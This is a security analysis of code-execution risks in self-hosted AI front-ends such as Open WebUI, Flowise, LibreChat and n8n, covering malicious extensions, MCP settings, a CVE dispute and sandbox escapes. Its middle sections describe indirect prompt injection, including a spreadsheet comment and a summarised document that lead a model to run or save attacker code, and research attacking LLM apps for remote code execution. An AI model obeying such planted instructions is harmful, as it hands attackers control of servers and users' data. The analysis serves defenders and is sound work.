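There seems to be no public report of a malicious listing on Open WebUI's community site. The attacker in the 2025 intrusion saved the Tool directly on the server, so it didn't come from the site. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because nobody audits the listings and a Tool can copy keys without its users noticing.

Attackers have put malicious extensions on a marketplace for similar software. OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own machines, with extensions called skills that they can install from a site named ClawHub. According to *2026-02-03 AI创业新闻* (2026), a digest of AI news, the company Koi Security examined 2,857 skills and found that 341, or about 12%, were malicious. In 335 of these, the attackers used a fake prerequisite to get Atomic Stealer, a program that steals data from Macs, onto the user's computer. An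 attacker wouldn't need this trick with an Open WebUI Tool, because saving the Tool is enough to run its code.

ComfyUI, a web interface for image-generating models, is a closer comparison because its extensions are also Python code. 404 Media's *Hackers Target AI Users With Malicious Stable Diffusion Tool on GitHub* describes an extension named ComfyUI_LLMVISION that stole users' login credentials. The group behind the extension said it opposed AI-generated art. Comfy (2025), the company that develops ComfyUI, later announced that it would stop published extensions from installing packages with pip, block verified extensions that contained obfuscated code, and scan for malicious code. These rules make extensions easier to review, but they also hinder honest developers who need an unusual package.

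Comfy's *Upscaler-4K Malicious Node Pack Post Mortem* describes two malicious packs that attackers still managed to upload to the company's registry between 17 and 19 October, apparently in 2025 (the post's summary gives the year as 2024, but its timeline gives 2025). A scanner flagged suspicious code on 21 October, and Comfy banned the packs after a manual review. By then they had been downloaded 790 times, although one person may account for several downloads. Without the scanner, the packs might have stayed up for months, but it didn't protect the people who installed them in the first few days.

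Marketplaces for MCP servers may also fail to catch malicious code. flyingpenguin's blog post *Ox Security Report* describes a test in which the company OX Security uploaded a malicious demonstration server to nine of eleven major marketplaces, none of which caught it.

### An MCP entry can be a command

MCP server marketplaces often give users a few lines of settings to paste into a front-end, and these lines can be as dangerous as a Python file.

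An application can connect to an MCP server in two main ways. With *Streamable HTTP*, the server is already running somewhere, and the application contacts it at a web address. With *stdio*, short for "standard input and output", the application starts the MCP server itself, as a program on the same machine, and exchanges text with it directly. The settings for a stdio server therefore have to include a command. This example follows the pattern of a harmless sample that Flowise shows in its form, as reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-HMGH-466J-FX4C* (2025):

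```json
{
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem", "/srv/reports"]
}
```

`npx` can download and run a JavaScript package, and `-y` skips the confirmation prompt. The package named here gives a model access to files in one folder. If the person filling in the form enters a different package, the server runs that one instead. An employee who copies an entry from a malicious setup guide, or gets one letter of the package name wrong when copying from a good guide, could start an attacker's program on the server without seeing any of its code.

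A list of permitted commands offers less protection than it seems to. According to flyingpenguin, Flowise restricted its MCP settings to certain commands. But `npx` runs packages, so a list that permits it without checking its arguments permits a huge number of programs that nobody on the project has reviewed.

Flowise's developers meant this feature to run commands. GitLab's *GHSA-6933-jpx5-q87q* (2025) attributes the danger to combining it with weak access control. Before version 3.0.6, Flowise had no user roles and required a login only if the owner had set a username and password.

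### Flowise's settings ran as JavaScript

Flowise also had a bug in the same form. Even an entry that named no command could run code, because the server executed the entry's text while reading it.

The entry is supposed to be JSON, a text format for data that a program can read without running any of it. But NVD's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025) traces the flaw to a routine called `convertToValidJSONString`, which passed the user's text to JavaScript's `Function()` constructor. Like `exec()` in Python, `Function()` can turn text into a running program. Judging by the routine's name, the developers probably wanted to allow for small mistakes that are common in pasted settings, such as single quotes instead of double ones, which JavaScript accepts but strict JSON doesn't.

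The code ran with the full rights of the Flowise server, so it could read files and start other programs. Version 3.0.6 fixed the flaw in September 2025.

OSV's *CVE-2025-59528* (2025) gives the Flowise flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 and assumes that an attacker needs no privileges. Flowise wrote in its own advisory that an attacker needs an API token, a credential for programs that use the server. Both may be right, but for different installations, since a server without a login presumably would not have required a token either.

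Attackers took a while to use the Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528. The Hacker News (2026) reported in April that VulnCheck had seen attempts from a single address on Starlink, a satellite internet service. It was the third Flowise flaw that attackers were known to have targeted. VulnCheck counted more than 12,000 exposed Flowise servers, but that figure doesn't show how many were still running a vulnerable version. Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution* attributes the detection to VulnCheck's Canary network, a set of decoys, so the attempts are good evidence that someone was looking for victims but don't show whether they found any.

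Whoever made these attempts sent the settings directly to the server. The code would also have run if a trusted user had pasted in the same text from a website, though neither The Hacker News nor Security Affairs describes such a case.

### Other front-ends and MCP

LibreChat, another self-hosted chat interface, had a similar problem without the JavaScript mistake. Brown (2026), in *LibreChat MCP Stdio Remote Command Execution*, explains that any registered user could add an MCP server by default, and that LibreChat didn't check the command used to start it. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22252 Detail*, the command ran as root inside the container.

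Open WebUI's built-in MCP support accepts only Streamable HTTP, so an entry contains a web address rather than a command for the front-end to run.

| Front-end | What an MCP entry could make the server do | Who could add one |
|---|---|---|
| Flowise before 3.0.6 | Run a command, or run the entry's text as JavaScript | Anyone who could reach a server without a login; otherwise someone with an API token |
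| LibreChat before 0.8.2-rc2 | Run a command | Any registered user, by default |
| Open WebUI | Connect to a web address | Administrators |

This is an advantage for Open WebUI, but many MCP servers support only stdio. The project offers *mcpo*, a separate program that starts such a server and translates between it and Open WebUI. Someone still has to give mcpo the command that starts the server, and a malicious package would run wherever mcpo runs. If mcpo runs in a container without access to Open WebUI's files or keys, the damage is much smaller. But if an administrator installs it on the same machine under the same account as Open WebUI, the package could read those files.

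An HTTP connection doesn't make the other server trustworthy either. Its owner can change what its tools do at any time.

### When the model writes the harmful code

Suppose a personnel department uses an assistant that answers questions about spreadsheets by writing and running Python. An employee uploads a table of job applications and asks for a chart. One applicant has written an instruction in the "other comments" field for the model to add extra lines to its program. The model receives the question and the table as one long text. If the model follows the applicant's instruction, the software runs the extra lines along with the code for the chart. The applicant only had to fill in a job application, and the employee may still get a good chart.

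*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, 2023) calls this kind of attack *indirect prompt injection*, because the instruction comes from material the model retrieves rather than from the user. The paper demonstrates attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and other systems, and argues that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions. Flowise also mixed the two, but its developers could fix the bug by reading the settings as data, whereas a language model has no equally reliable way to read a comment without being influenced by it.

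Prompt injection leads to code execution only if the software around the model runs what the model writes. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, searched for this combination in 11 frameworks, the libraries from which developers build LLM applications. Their system, LLMSmith, worked in three stages:

1. It read each framework's source code and traced which functions available to developers eventually led to a dangerous one, such as `exec()`.
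2. It looked for applications that used those functions, on code-sharing sites and in app markets.
3. It sent prompts to the applications to see whether code really ran. This was necessary because a model can make up a plausible result without running anything, and because some applications had protections that blocked simple attempts.

In LangChain, a popular framework, a function for asking questions about a table gave the model a Python tool. The tool passed the model's answer to `exec()`, which Open WebUI also uses to load a Tool.

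Liu and colleagues found 20 vulnerabilities, 19 of which allowed remote code execution. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17, and 13 received CVE numbers. Of the 51 applications they tested, they successfully attacked 17, running code on 16 and manipulating a database query on the other. They had chosen applications that looked likely to be vulnerable, so the results don't show that a third of all LLM applications were. The attacks used models from 2023 and 2024, and the tester typed the prompts into the applications instead of hiding them in a document.

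Liu and colleagues doubted that conventional sandboxes were practical for these frameworks, because such sandboxes were too large and might break useful features. That doubt is much less convincing now that Open WebUI runs model-written Python in a browser sandbox by default.

Langflow's CSV Agent component uses LangChain to answer questions about tables. LangChain requires developers to turn on its Python tool with a setting named `allow_dangerous_code`. NVD's *CVE-2026-27966 Detail* records that Langflow had hardcoded this setting to `True`, so a prompt injection could run Python and operating system commands on the server. People building workflows saw a component for reading spreadsheets and had no option to turn the Python tool off. Version 1.8.0 fixed the problem.

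A function can be dangerous even if it isn't designed to run whole programs. In Langroid, another framework, an attacker could get the model to write a malicious formula for a table calculation, and the function that evaluated the formula could then run commands.

### Few known flaws need a model

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, studied how many flaws in AI software depend on a model's behaviour. They collected 2,888 vulnerability records from three public databases, covering 230 open-source projects listed on huntr, a site that pays people for finding flaws in AI software. Five researchers then worked out how an attack on each flaw would proceed, labelling the flaws separately before discussing disagreements.

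Ma and colleagues judged 2,772 of the records unrelated to language models. Of the remaining 116, an attacker could exploit 75 without any action by a model, while the other 41 required a model to act. One of the 75 was a 2024 Open WebUI flaw that let an attacker write files through an ordinary request to the server. They also checked an earlier collection of 1,229 flaws, LLMSCBench, and found only 11 that required a model to act.

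The 41 flaws differ in what the software did with the model's output.

| What the software did | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Ran code or formulas that the model wrote | 20 |
| Ran database queries that the model wrote | 7 |
| Let the model choose a tool, or its arguments, for a privileged action | 7 |
| Displayed the model's output as part of a web page without making it safe | 4 |
| Interpreted structured output, such as a tool call, in an unsafe way | 3 |

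Running generated code is the largest group, at almost half. The 41 flaws are also serious, with 21 of them rated critical.

These numbers probably understate the importance of prompt injection. Ma and colleagues left doubtful cases out of the 41, and the collection ends in 2025, before many organisations began letting models use a command line for hours at a time. Vulnerability databases also record mistakes in software, and there may be no mistake to record when a prompt injection causes a model to misuse a tool that works as its developers intended. The same is true when an administrator imports a malicious Tool, so the databases can't show which of these two attacks is more common.

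"AI vulnerability" is a poor description of most flaws in AI software. The flaw is more often a missing permission check or a badly handled file name than a tricked chatbot, which is what someone who reads the phrase in a news report may reasonably imagine.

### Only prompt injection needs a model

A malicious import, like any saved Tool, runs even if no model is connected. LibreChat and Flowise would also have run a command from their MCP settings without a model. Only the spreadsheet attack needs one.

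An organisation that filters suspicious prompts but lets every department head import plugins leaves the easier route open to attackers. The useful measures for imports and MCP settings are ordinary administrative ones: letting only a few people add them, specifying exact package versions, and having someone read the code.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that the model usually carries an attack to a weakness that already exists in the application. They built a test application called TicketOracle and tried to make seven models trigger requests that the server should not have made. Some models were much easier to manipulate than others in the same application. Switching to a more resistant model therefore lowers the chance of a successful prompt injection attack, but it does not fix the weakness in the application.

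Restricting what the software does with the model's output is more reliable. Ma and colleagues give an example from LlamaIndex, a framework that ran database queries written by a model. An attacker could use the database command `ATTACH` to create files on the server. When Ma and colleagues asked an AI agent to repair the flaw, it wrote a filter that rejected queries containing forbidden words, including harmless queries that used "attach" as a name. LlamaIndex's developers instead configured the database to block the operation itself. Their fix works however the model words the query, and it still allows "attach" as a column name.

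A Tool's author can apply the same principle by treating the model's arguments as plain data. If the installed Tools do this and model-written Python runs only in the browser, as it does by default, code brought in through the Import button is probably a greater danger to an Open WebUI server than a poisoned spreadsheet.

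## Is code execution by a permitted user a vulnerability?

Code execution by a permitted user is usually not a vulnerability. A vulnerability gives somebody an ability they shouldn't have, and an Open WebUI user with the `workspace.tools` permission should be able to run Python on the server. In January 2026, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which publishes software flaws for the security company Trend Micro, nevertheless listed this ability as a high-severity vulnerability, CVE-2026-0766. It didn't withdraw the record until September.

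### Eleven months of correspondence

On 9 October 2025, the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) reported a finding to Open WebUI about the loader, which passes a Tool's source text to `exec()`. Open WebUI closed the report the next day without saying why. According to the timeline in ZDI's *(0Day) Open WebUI load_tool_module_by_id Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026), ZDI asked for the reason on 15 October and asked about a fix in November. In December it gave notice that it would publish the finding as a "0-day", a flaw with no fix. The advisory, ZDI-26-032, came out on 9 January 2026, and the CVE record followed two weeks later with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10.

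Open WebUI still defends closing the report but says it was a mistake not to explain why. The omission probably mattered, since ZDI agreed with the project's reasoning within two days of the CVE Program forwarding it in July 2026.

ZDI was also slow. It didn't answer the project's first formal dispute, filed on 4 May. On 8 July it agreed to mark the record as disputed or rejected, but it didn't do so until 2 September, eight weeks later, after Open WebUI had sent five reminders to ZDI or the CVE Program. The US National Vulnerability Database now lists the record as rejected too, as a copy at GCVE (2026) shows.

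ZDI had also reported the installation of packages from a Tool's header as a separate flaw, CVE-2026-0765. According to the CVE Program's record, *CVE-2026-0765* (2026), ZDI rejected it the same day, again because the extension system is meant to work this way.

ZDI withdrew its own records, so these rejections are not decisions by a neutral third party. Its advisories are still online, and the updates at the end of them attribute the "intended functionality" explanation to the vendor without endorsing it. Open WebUI is the only source for ZDI's agreement in July.

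An outside body did decide a dispute over curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's lead developer describes the case in *a CVE dispute* (Stenberg, 2026). The curl team had fixed a bug in how the program checks a website's certificate, but refused to give it a CVE number because an attack needed a long series of unlikely conditions. The reporter appealed to MITRE, which sided with curl more than four months later.

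### The maintainers' case

Open WebUI argues that ZDI's record describes a user with permission to run code on the server doing so. The permission is off by default for ordinary users, and the project equates it with shell access in its security policy. Other products also run code from permitted users. Jupyter runs whatever people type into a notebook, n8n runs code that people put into automated workflows, and Home Assistant runs the scripts of whoever manages the house. If Open WebUI needs a CVE because it runs code that a permitted user saves, Jupyter presumably needs one for running notebook code.

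The project also objects to the score. ZDI assumed that an attacker needs only low privileges, whereas Open WebUI regards `workspace.tools` as equivalent to root. Changing that one value lowers the score from 8.8 to 7.2, which still counts as high, so the score matters much less than whether the record should exist.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) mostly support the project. Numbering authorities, such as ZDI, are organisations that may issue CVE numbers. The rules say a vulnerability involves violating "an explicit or implicit security policy". Issuers should not treat a "well-documented or commonly-understood" change from the default settings as a vulnerability if an authorised user made it, and an administrator who grants `workspace.tools` makes this kind of change. This version took effect on 25 August 2026 and doesn't apply to older records,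 so it can help assess this case but can't have decided it.

Open WebUI goes too far, though, when it writes that the rules leave the decision to the vendor. Issuers should agree with a supplier who says that a vulnerability exists, but the rules on identifying vulnerabilities contain no matching instruction for a supplier who says that none exists. This omission is sensible, because such an instruction would let any company dismiss an embarrassing flaw by calling it a feature.

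### The case against the design

In its advisory, ZDI blames the loader for not validating the user's text. This objection is weak because no check on the text could make a program editor safe. A more convincing objection is that Open WebUI works as its developers intended, but they should have designed it differently.

An administrator grants the permission through a setting called "Tools Access". The label suggests a few extra chat features to someone who knows tools as the things that let a chatbot look up the weather. Few administrators would misread a setting called "Shell Access". The project has explained the danger in its security policy since at least May 2026, but an administrator setting up accounts may never open that page.

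The comparison with notebooks is also imperfect. Anyone who gives a colleague a Jupyter account knows the colleague will run code, because a notebook has little other use. Most people with an Open WebUI account only want to chat, so an administrator may turn on every workspace feature for a whole department without expecting its members to write code. Open WebUI is designed for trusted networks, but in an organisation of 5,000 people, some users will be careless and a few may be hostile.

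In their 2023 secure-by-design guidance, CISA and partner agencies in other countries asked software makers to take more responsibility for their customers' security. They wanted products to be safe as delivered and to come with "loosening guides" that explain the risk of relaxing a setting, instead of hardening guides that leave the customer to make the product safe. Open WebUI does well on the first point, at least for Tools, because ordinary users can't save them until an administrator changes the default. It does less well on the second, because it sends anyone with sensitive data to a Hardening Guide.

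The most serious problem is that the permission is all or nothing. An administrator may want to let an analyst add a weather tool, but the same permission lets the analyst read everyone's chats and copy the provider keys. Even perfect documentation would not fix this, because Open WebUI has no narrower permission for the administrator to grant.

All this is a good reason to want a different design, but it doesn't justify a CVE record. Administrators use these records to find out which versions to replace, and no version of Open WebUI fixes this behavior, because the project intends to keep the feature. Before the rejection, Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting open-webui package* (2026), an entry in a security company's database, advised users worried about CVE-2026-0765 to upgrade to version 0.8.11. Upgrading would have cleared the warning, but newer versions still install packages from a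 Tool's header by design.

### Did someone gain a power the administrator had not knowingly granted?

In most cases, the answer depends on whether the administrator knew that the permission allowed users to run code. But a CVE record covers every installation of a product, so it can't depend on whether one administrator read the documentation. A fairer standard is what an administrator would know after reading it.

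By that standard, a user who writes a Tool gains nothing, because the administrator had already granted them a permission that the project describes as shell access. If the administrator didn't understand the setting, the server is still in danger, but the remedy is to turn the permission off.

Before version 0.9.5, someone who could only edit a shared Tool could gain the ability to run code without having `workspace.tools`. GitLab's description of this flaw, CVE-2026-45395, uses the project's own comparison with shell access to support the report. If `workspace.tools` decides who may run code, then a way around it is a vulnerability. Open WebUI relies on the same comparison against ZDI, so it couldn't consistently ignore it here. To its credit, it accepted the report and fixed the flaw.

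The bug in OSV's record showed Tools' source code, including any keys in it, to people with read-only access. It passes the same test, and the project accepted that report too.

The written policy excludes more reports than this practice does. Under its ninth rule, Open WebUI closes reports of "any attack chain through Tools or Functions" as intended behaviour. Taken literally, this would exclude the editing flaw and every attack that starts with a stolen login and ends with a malicious Tool, although the project has fixed several flaws of that kind. A researcher who finds another could reasonably conclude that reporting it is pointless. The project may also bar researchers who take a closed report to an outside issuer. It invites them to reply with new evidence instead, which is fair only if they know why it closed the report.

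The visitor to a server without a login is a harder case. In the 2025 intrusion, the attacker could save a Tool because the training system treated every visitor as an administrator, which the owner surely didn't want. But turning off the login is a documented choice, and the software behaved as documented. The attacker gained a power that nobody had knowingly granted because the machine was accidentally put on the internet, which was a mistake in the deployment and not in the product. An owner who copied a quick-start configuration may not have known that it turned off the login, but that is a fault in the guide.

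A CVE record would not have helped this owner, because updating Open WebUI would have left the server just as exposed. Having the login off would count as a vulnerability if it were the default, because under the CVE Program's rules, issuers should treat default settings that allow direct exploitation as vulnerabilities.

### Rejected records remain visible

A CVE record creates work even for people who don't know about the dispute behind it. Stenberg estimates that about thirty billion installations contain curl's code, and argues that each new record makes security teams around the world look for updates. Open WebUI has far fewer users, but an administrator whose scanner reports a severity score of 8.8 still has to investigate.

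Withdrawing the record doesn't always end this work, because many databases copy a record once and don't update it when its status changes. On 30 October 2026, Open WebUI looked up all 26 of its rejected CVEs in several databases and published the results in *Rejected CVEs in Vulnerability Databases* (2026). Positive Technologies showed all 26 as active, Vulmon showed 20, and SentinelOne showed 9. Rapid7 had marked all 26 as rejected, and INCIBE had marked all but one. The project lists only databases that it has contacted about the problem, so these figures don't show how common outdated records are across all databases.

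The errors can also spread to other people's software. The Vulners database attached two withdrawn records to `openwebui-token-tracking`, a third-party package that depends on Open WebUI. The package's developers can't fix a flaw that the issuer has withdrawn. Open WebUI complains about these listings in its notes on Vulners.

GitHub avoided this with at least one of ZDI's records. In that record, ZDI claimed that people on the same network can intercept passwords if an administrator runs Open WebUI without encryption, which is true of any web application. Open WebUI's *CVE-2026-0767* (2026) quotes a maintainer of GitHub's advisory database as saying that the team had doubts about this record and two others and had left them unreviewed. Unreviewed entries don't trigger alerts from Dependabot, GitHub's service for warning developers about vulnerable packages. ZDI withdrew the password record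 as well.

### Nineteen real flaws without an alert

In October 2026 the same review system held up warnings about real flaws. Open WebUI had published 19 advisories on 27 and 28 September, for flaws it had already fixed, and had asked GitHub for CVE numbers. These were presumably the September advisories that included three ways of acting as another user. The requests were still pending on 12 October, when VulnCheck, which also issues CVE numbers, published its own records for all 19. GitHub then declined the project's requests as duplicates.

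Open WebUI says that nobody contacted it beforehand, and that VulnCheck credited the wrong people in 16 of the records until the project objected. The worse problem for administrators was that GitHub's copies of the records didn't name the affected package or versions, so Dependabot had nothing to match and by mid-November had not sent an alert for any of the 19. Even working alerts would probably not have reached many administrators, because Dependabot checks the package lists in GitHub repositories, and someone who installs Open WebUI with a single Docker command usually has no such list.

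This account comes from Open WebUI, which is a party to the dispute. VulnCheck's position has some support. The advisories had been public for two weeks without CVE numbers, and Open WebUI itself says GitHub agreed with VulnCheck about who could issue them. The CVE Program's rules recommend, but do not require, that an outside issuer try to notify the supplier. Outside issuers can also assign numbers to flaws that lack them. OSV's *CVE-2026-56400* (2026) shows that VulnCheck did this in July for the old flaw that let an attacker run code after one click by an administrator.

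Open WebUI now waits for GitHub to assign a number before publishing an advisory, so the advisory appears about four weeks or longer after the fix. The wait should make alerts more accurate, and it gives administrators time to update before the details appear. But the code is public, so an attacker can compare two versions to see what changed. The project has already noticed people using automated tools to monitor its code for fixes and then reporting the fixed flaws as their own discoveries. An attacker could do the same before the advisory appears, when administrators may not know that the update is urgent.

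Publishing a vulnerability can also leave defenders little time before attacks begin. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers reached VulnCheck's decoys within a day of the company publishing CVE records for a medical records system.

An administrator can quickly check a doubtful scanner result by looking up the record at cve.org, where "REJECTED" means the issuer has withdrawn it. A missing alert is harder to notice, so installing new releases of Open WebUI promptly is safer than waiting for a scanner alert.

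## Which design choices reduce the risk?

A front-end that accepts no code from the browser can't run an attacker's Tool, so leaving the feature out is the strongest protection. In many installations, most users only want to chat and would hardly miss it. If people do need extensions, running them without access to the front-end's data protects more than putting the whole application in a container. Permission checks and code review reduce the risk least, since the server still runs whatever gets past them.

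### Switching extensions off

An administrator who doesn't need Tools or Functions can set `ENABLE_PLUGINS` to `false`. It makes sense to test the result, because Open WebUI's security policy also mentions "related switches" without listing them, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-45672* (2026) describes a server address that worked even when the switch for code execution was off. The weather tool with two print statements works well as a test. If extensions are off, the server should refuse to save it, and "The file is loading" should not appear in the server's output.

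On a server that people use only for chatting, the switch disables nothing they need. A hospital would lose the filter that removes patients' details, and a company might lose the pipe that connects it to its model provider. They would have to rebuild these as separate services. External tool servers are a different feature and should keep working.

Turning extensions off prevents somebody with a stolen administrator login from saving a program on the server, but only if they can't turn extensions back on from the admin panel. A switch in the server's start-up configuration is therefore safer than one on a settings page, because a web login can't change it. Even with extensions off, the intruder can still change accounts and other settings, and may be able to read chats.

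Few hobbyists will ever look for a switch that turns off a risky feature, so the default matters more than the option. n8n is a program for building automated workflows out of boxes called nodes. NewReleases' *2.0.0 (2025-12-08)* (2025) shows that version 2.0.0 disabled, by default, the node that runs operating system commands. This reduces the risk for owners who never change the setting, and those who need the node can turn it back on.

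NetBox, an application for documenting computer networks, supports plugins but doesn't let users add them through the web interface. NetBox's *Plugin Parameters* warns that plugins have the same access as NetBox itself, so the code is no safer than an Open WebUI Tool. But a plugin has no effect until someone lists it in the server's configuration, so an attacker with a stolen web login can't add one to run code. Anyone who can edit that configuration can normally run programs on the server already.

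This is less convenient, because a department that wants a weather tool has to ask whoever runs the server instead of just clicking Import. That seems appropriate for a feature that Open WebUI equates with shell access.

### Running the code somewhere else

The weather tool can run as a separate tool server instead of inside the front-end. It would receive "Paris" over the network and send back "25 degrees". An attacker who tampered with it could still steal the key for the weather service, record the cities people ask about and return false or malicious text. They could not read the front-end's database, as long as the tool server runs in its own container or on its own machine.

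Open WebUI recommends external tool servers for extensions that need "hard isolation", a graphics processor or libraries that conflict with the main server's own. It says most teams end up using both external servers and in-process extensions, but this leaves the Tool editor available to an attacker. External tool servers reduce the risk of RCE on the front-end only if the administrator also disables in-process extensions, or at least lets very few people save them.

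Somebody also has to install the extra server, update it and control who can reach it. OpenAI tells plugin developers that only the hosting environment restricts their server-side code's network access, and that they should check the user's authorisation on every tool call. A carelessly run tool server can therefore become a second machine an attacker can take over, though one with less on it.

Model-written code can also run outside the server entirely, in the user's browser, as it does by default in Open WebUI, which uses Pyodide. The server's owner then doesn't pay for the processor time, and if a poisoned document led the model to include a cryptocurrency miner in the code, the miner would have to run in a browser tab. The drawback is that the code can't use the server's files or keep running after the user closes the tab.

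Running code in the browser protects the user's account only if the browser also isolates that code from the front-end's page. Open WebUI's changelog, as reproduced by Cloudron, a platform for installing web applications, describes its code interpreter as "running securely within a sandboxed browser environment". That description was fair for the server's files, but it wasn't true of the user's account until version 0.10.0.

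Administrators who choose Pyodide for safety may also get less help if someone finds a flaw in it. Open WebUI now labels this engine "legacy", and its security policy is usually to decline reports about legacy features unless the supported replacement has the same flaw. The policy makes an exception for legacy features without a replacement. Pyodide might qualify, since the recommended alternative, Open Terminal, runs code on a server and not in the browser.

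### Models can now save Tools

Version 0.13.0, released on 3 November 2026, weakens the separation between model-written code and Tools. According to the release notes at Releasebot, a model can now create a private Python tool in the workspace when an administrator or an ordinary user with permission to create Tools asks for one. The notes explain how to turn the feature off for each model, which suggests that it is on by default.

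An administrator might ask a model to summarise a document that contains an instruction to create a Tool. If the model follows the instruction, the code goes into the workspace rather than to Pyodide. Assuming the server loads it like any other Tool, it runs in the front-end's process as soon as the server saves it. The notes don't mention a confirmation step for this feature, although Open WebUI can make some tool calls wait for the user's approval. There seems to be no public report of such an attack, but the feature is only a month old.

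Open WebUI's *Known & Accepted Risks* lists the unpredictability of models as a risk the project can't eliminate. The project relies partly on limiting a model to the privileges of the user it works for. This restricts a model working for someone who may only chat, but does little to restrict one working for an administrator, whose privileges include running code on the server. Turning off Tool Creation for every model closes this route, and administrators can also avoid it by chatting from an ordinary account without `workspace.tools`.

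### n8n's sandboxes

Putting a sandbox inside the server process could keep the convenience of Tools, but it may not remove the danger. n8n has tried several versions of this design. Its Code node runs JavaScript or Python that a user types into a workflow, and people have escaped the sandbox, with publicly documented consequences.

Before version 2.0.0, n8n's Code node ran Python on the server with Pyodide by default. Corgea's *n8n Vulnerable to Arbitrary Command Execution in Pyodide based Python Code Node* reproduces n8n's advisory on a flaw that let anyone who could edit a workflow run commands on that server with n8n's own privileges. Code that gets past Pyodide's restrictions in a browser is still inside a web page, which can't start programs on the computer, but on n8n's server it was inside a process that could. MITRE's *CVE-2025-68668* (2025), the official record of the flaw, includes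 a CISA assessment from 26 December 2025 that found no sign of attacks.

n8n 2.0.0 blocked Pyodide altogether and switched on *task runners* by default. A task runner is a separate process that executes code for the Code node. It connects to n8n with a shared secret, collects a task, runs it and sends back the result. n8n's *Set up task runners* describes two modes:

- In *internal* mode, n8n starts the runner itself, on the same machine and under the same operating system account.
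- In *external* mode, the runner has its own container next to n8n.

In both modes the runner also restricts what the code may do within Python or JavaScript, but four records from January to June 2026 describe ways around those restrictions. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0863* (2026) traces the first to Python's string formatting and exception handling. Two more appeared in February. NVD's *CVE-2026-27494 Detail* concerns Python objects that the sandbox should have restricted, and OSV's *CVE-2026-27495* (2026) concerns the JavaScript runner. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49444* (2026), from June, describes another escape from the Python sandbox.

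For the first three, the records also describe how the damage depends on the mode. In internal mode, an attacker could take over the whole n8n installation. In external mode, the attacker could reach only the runner's container and might be able to interfere with other people's tasks there. This is useful evidence for separate containers because only the runner's location differs, but it comes from an assessment of what an attacker could reach, not from an experiment.

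n8n now calls internal mode "insecure by design" and has deprecated it from version 3.0, which n8n's *v3.0 Breaking changes* scheduled for October 2026. Administrators can easily get this wrong. INCIBE's record of the January flaw gives n8n's official Docker image as an example of external mode, but according to n8n the runner comes in a second image that the administrator has to add. An installation where nobody has chosen a mode uses the internal one.

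The runners also don't cover every place where n8n accepts code. SecurityWeek reports a flaw with a severity score of 9.9 in the engine for *expressions*, the small formulas people write in a node's ordinary fields. n8n's *v2.0 breaking changes* notes that the runners' secure mode doesn't affect those expressions. To move code out of a server, a developer has to find every feature that runs it, including those people don't usually think of as programming.

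### Why sandboxes inside a language fail

A sandbox inside a language has to let code use most of the language while blocking access to a few dangerous functions. This is very difficult in Python because its objects are so closely connected. Even an empty string links to its class, which links to a more general one, and from the most general class a program can find many others in memory. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an attack on a template engine that starts from an empty string and follows such links to a function that runs system commands, without having to name that function in the usual way.

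n8n's expression engine used a more careful method than searching for forbidden words. It turned the program into an *abstract syntax tree*, a structured outline of its statements, and rejected or neutralised dangerous parts before running anything. Researchers at the security company JFrog nevertheless found a way through, SecurityWeek reports, because the engine still accepted a deprecated JavaScript statement that almost nobody uses. The people who write such a filter have to think of every feature of the language, including forgotten ones and those that a later version adds. The attacker needs only one that they missed.

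An operating system checks a program's requests rather than its code. To open a file or a network connection, a program has to send a request, called a *system call*, to the *kernel*, the central part of the operating system. The kernel checks which account the process runs under and what limits apply to it. It receives the same request whether the code got there through an empty string or an old statement. The processor helps by keeping one process from reading another's memory.

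Some sandboxes fall between the two. TanStack, a group that makes JavaScript libraries, compares three of them for running model-written programs in its guide *Code Mode Isolate Drivers*. They include `isolated-vm`, which gives the code its own memory area within the JavaScript engine, and QuickJS, a small engine compiled to WebAssembly, a format that browsers also use to confine programs. TanStack rates `isolated-vm` as fast and QuickJS as slower, without giving figures. Code in either one shares less with the host program than code behind a filter does, but the application's developer can still hand it an object through which it can reach the host.

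The repeated escapes from n8n's sandboxes fit the explanation well, but they don't give a failure rate. Nobody knows how many people tried to escape and gave up, and researchers probably look harder at a product after its first such flaw. A sandbox inside the language is still worth having as an extra obstacle, provided that the operating system also limits what the process running it can do.

#### What the move cost n8n

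n8n's *Task Runners for Code node* reports that running users' code in a separate process increased speed from about 6 to about 35 workflow executions per second, because the code no longer held up the main program. This is the developer's own best-case result, for JavaScript only, and the test used a separate process rather than a container or virtual machine. Open WebUI might gain speed from the same change, because a Tool with a blocking function stalls everyone's requests.

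External runners added maintenance work. When n8n runs on several worker machines, each needs its own runner container, and the runner's version has to match n8n's. According to a user's post on n8n's forum, *PSA* (2026), an upgrade in February 2026 made external runners crash on startup, because the image contained a copy of `isolated-vm` built for an older version of Node.js, the program that runs n8n's JavaScript. Code nodes stopped working for administrators who had followed the safer advice to use external runners. A fix on 6 March repaired only the main image.

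Some workflows also needed changes because the secure mode blocks code that runs text as a program. A convenience function that depended on running text this way no longer works in the Code node.

### Limits set by the operating system

Open WebUI's *Supply Chain and Security Scanners* makes whoever deploys a server-side execution engine responsible for isolating it. The first step is to run the code under an account with few rights rather than as root, which is how Open WebUI's default container runs it. n8n's *Harden task runners* recommends the account `nobody`, a file system that is read-only except for a small temporary folder, and an image without a shell or a package manager.

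An attacker who breaks into such a runner has to work with the software already installed. A script that tries to open a shell and download a cryptocurrency miner fails at the first step, although a more patient attacker can do a lot in plain Python. The same limits also make more work for the administrator. An Open WebUI server that can't write to its program folders can't install the packages listed in a Tool's header, so the administrator has to build them into the image.

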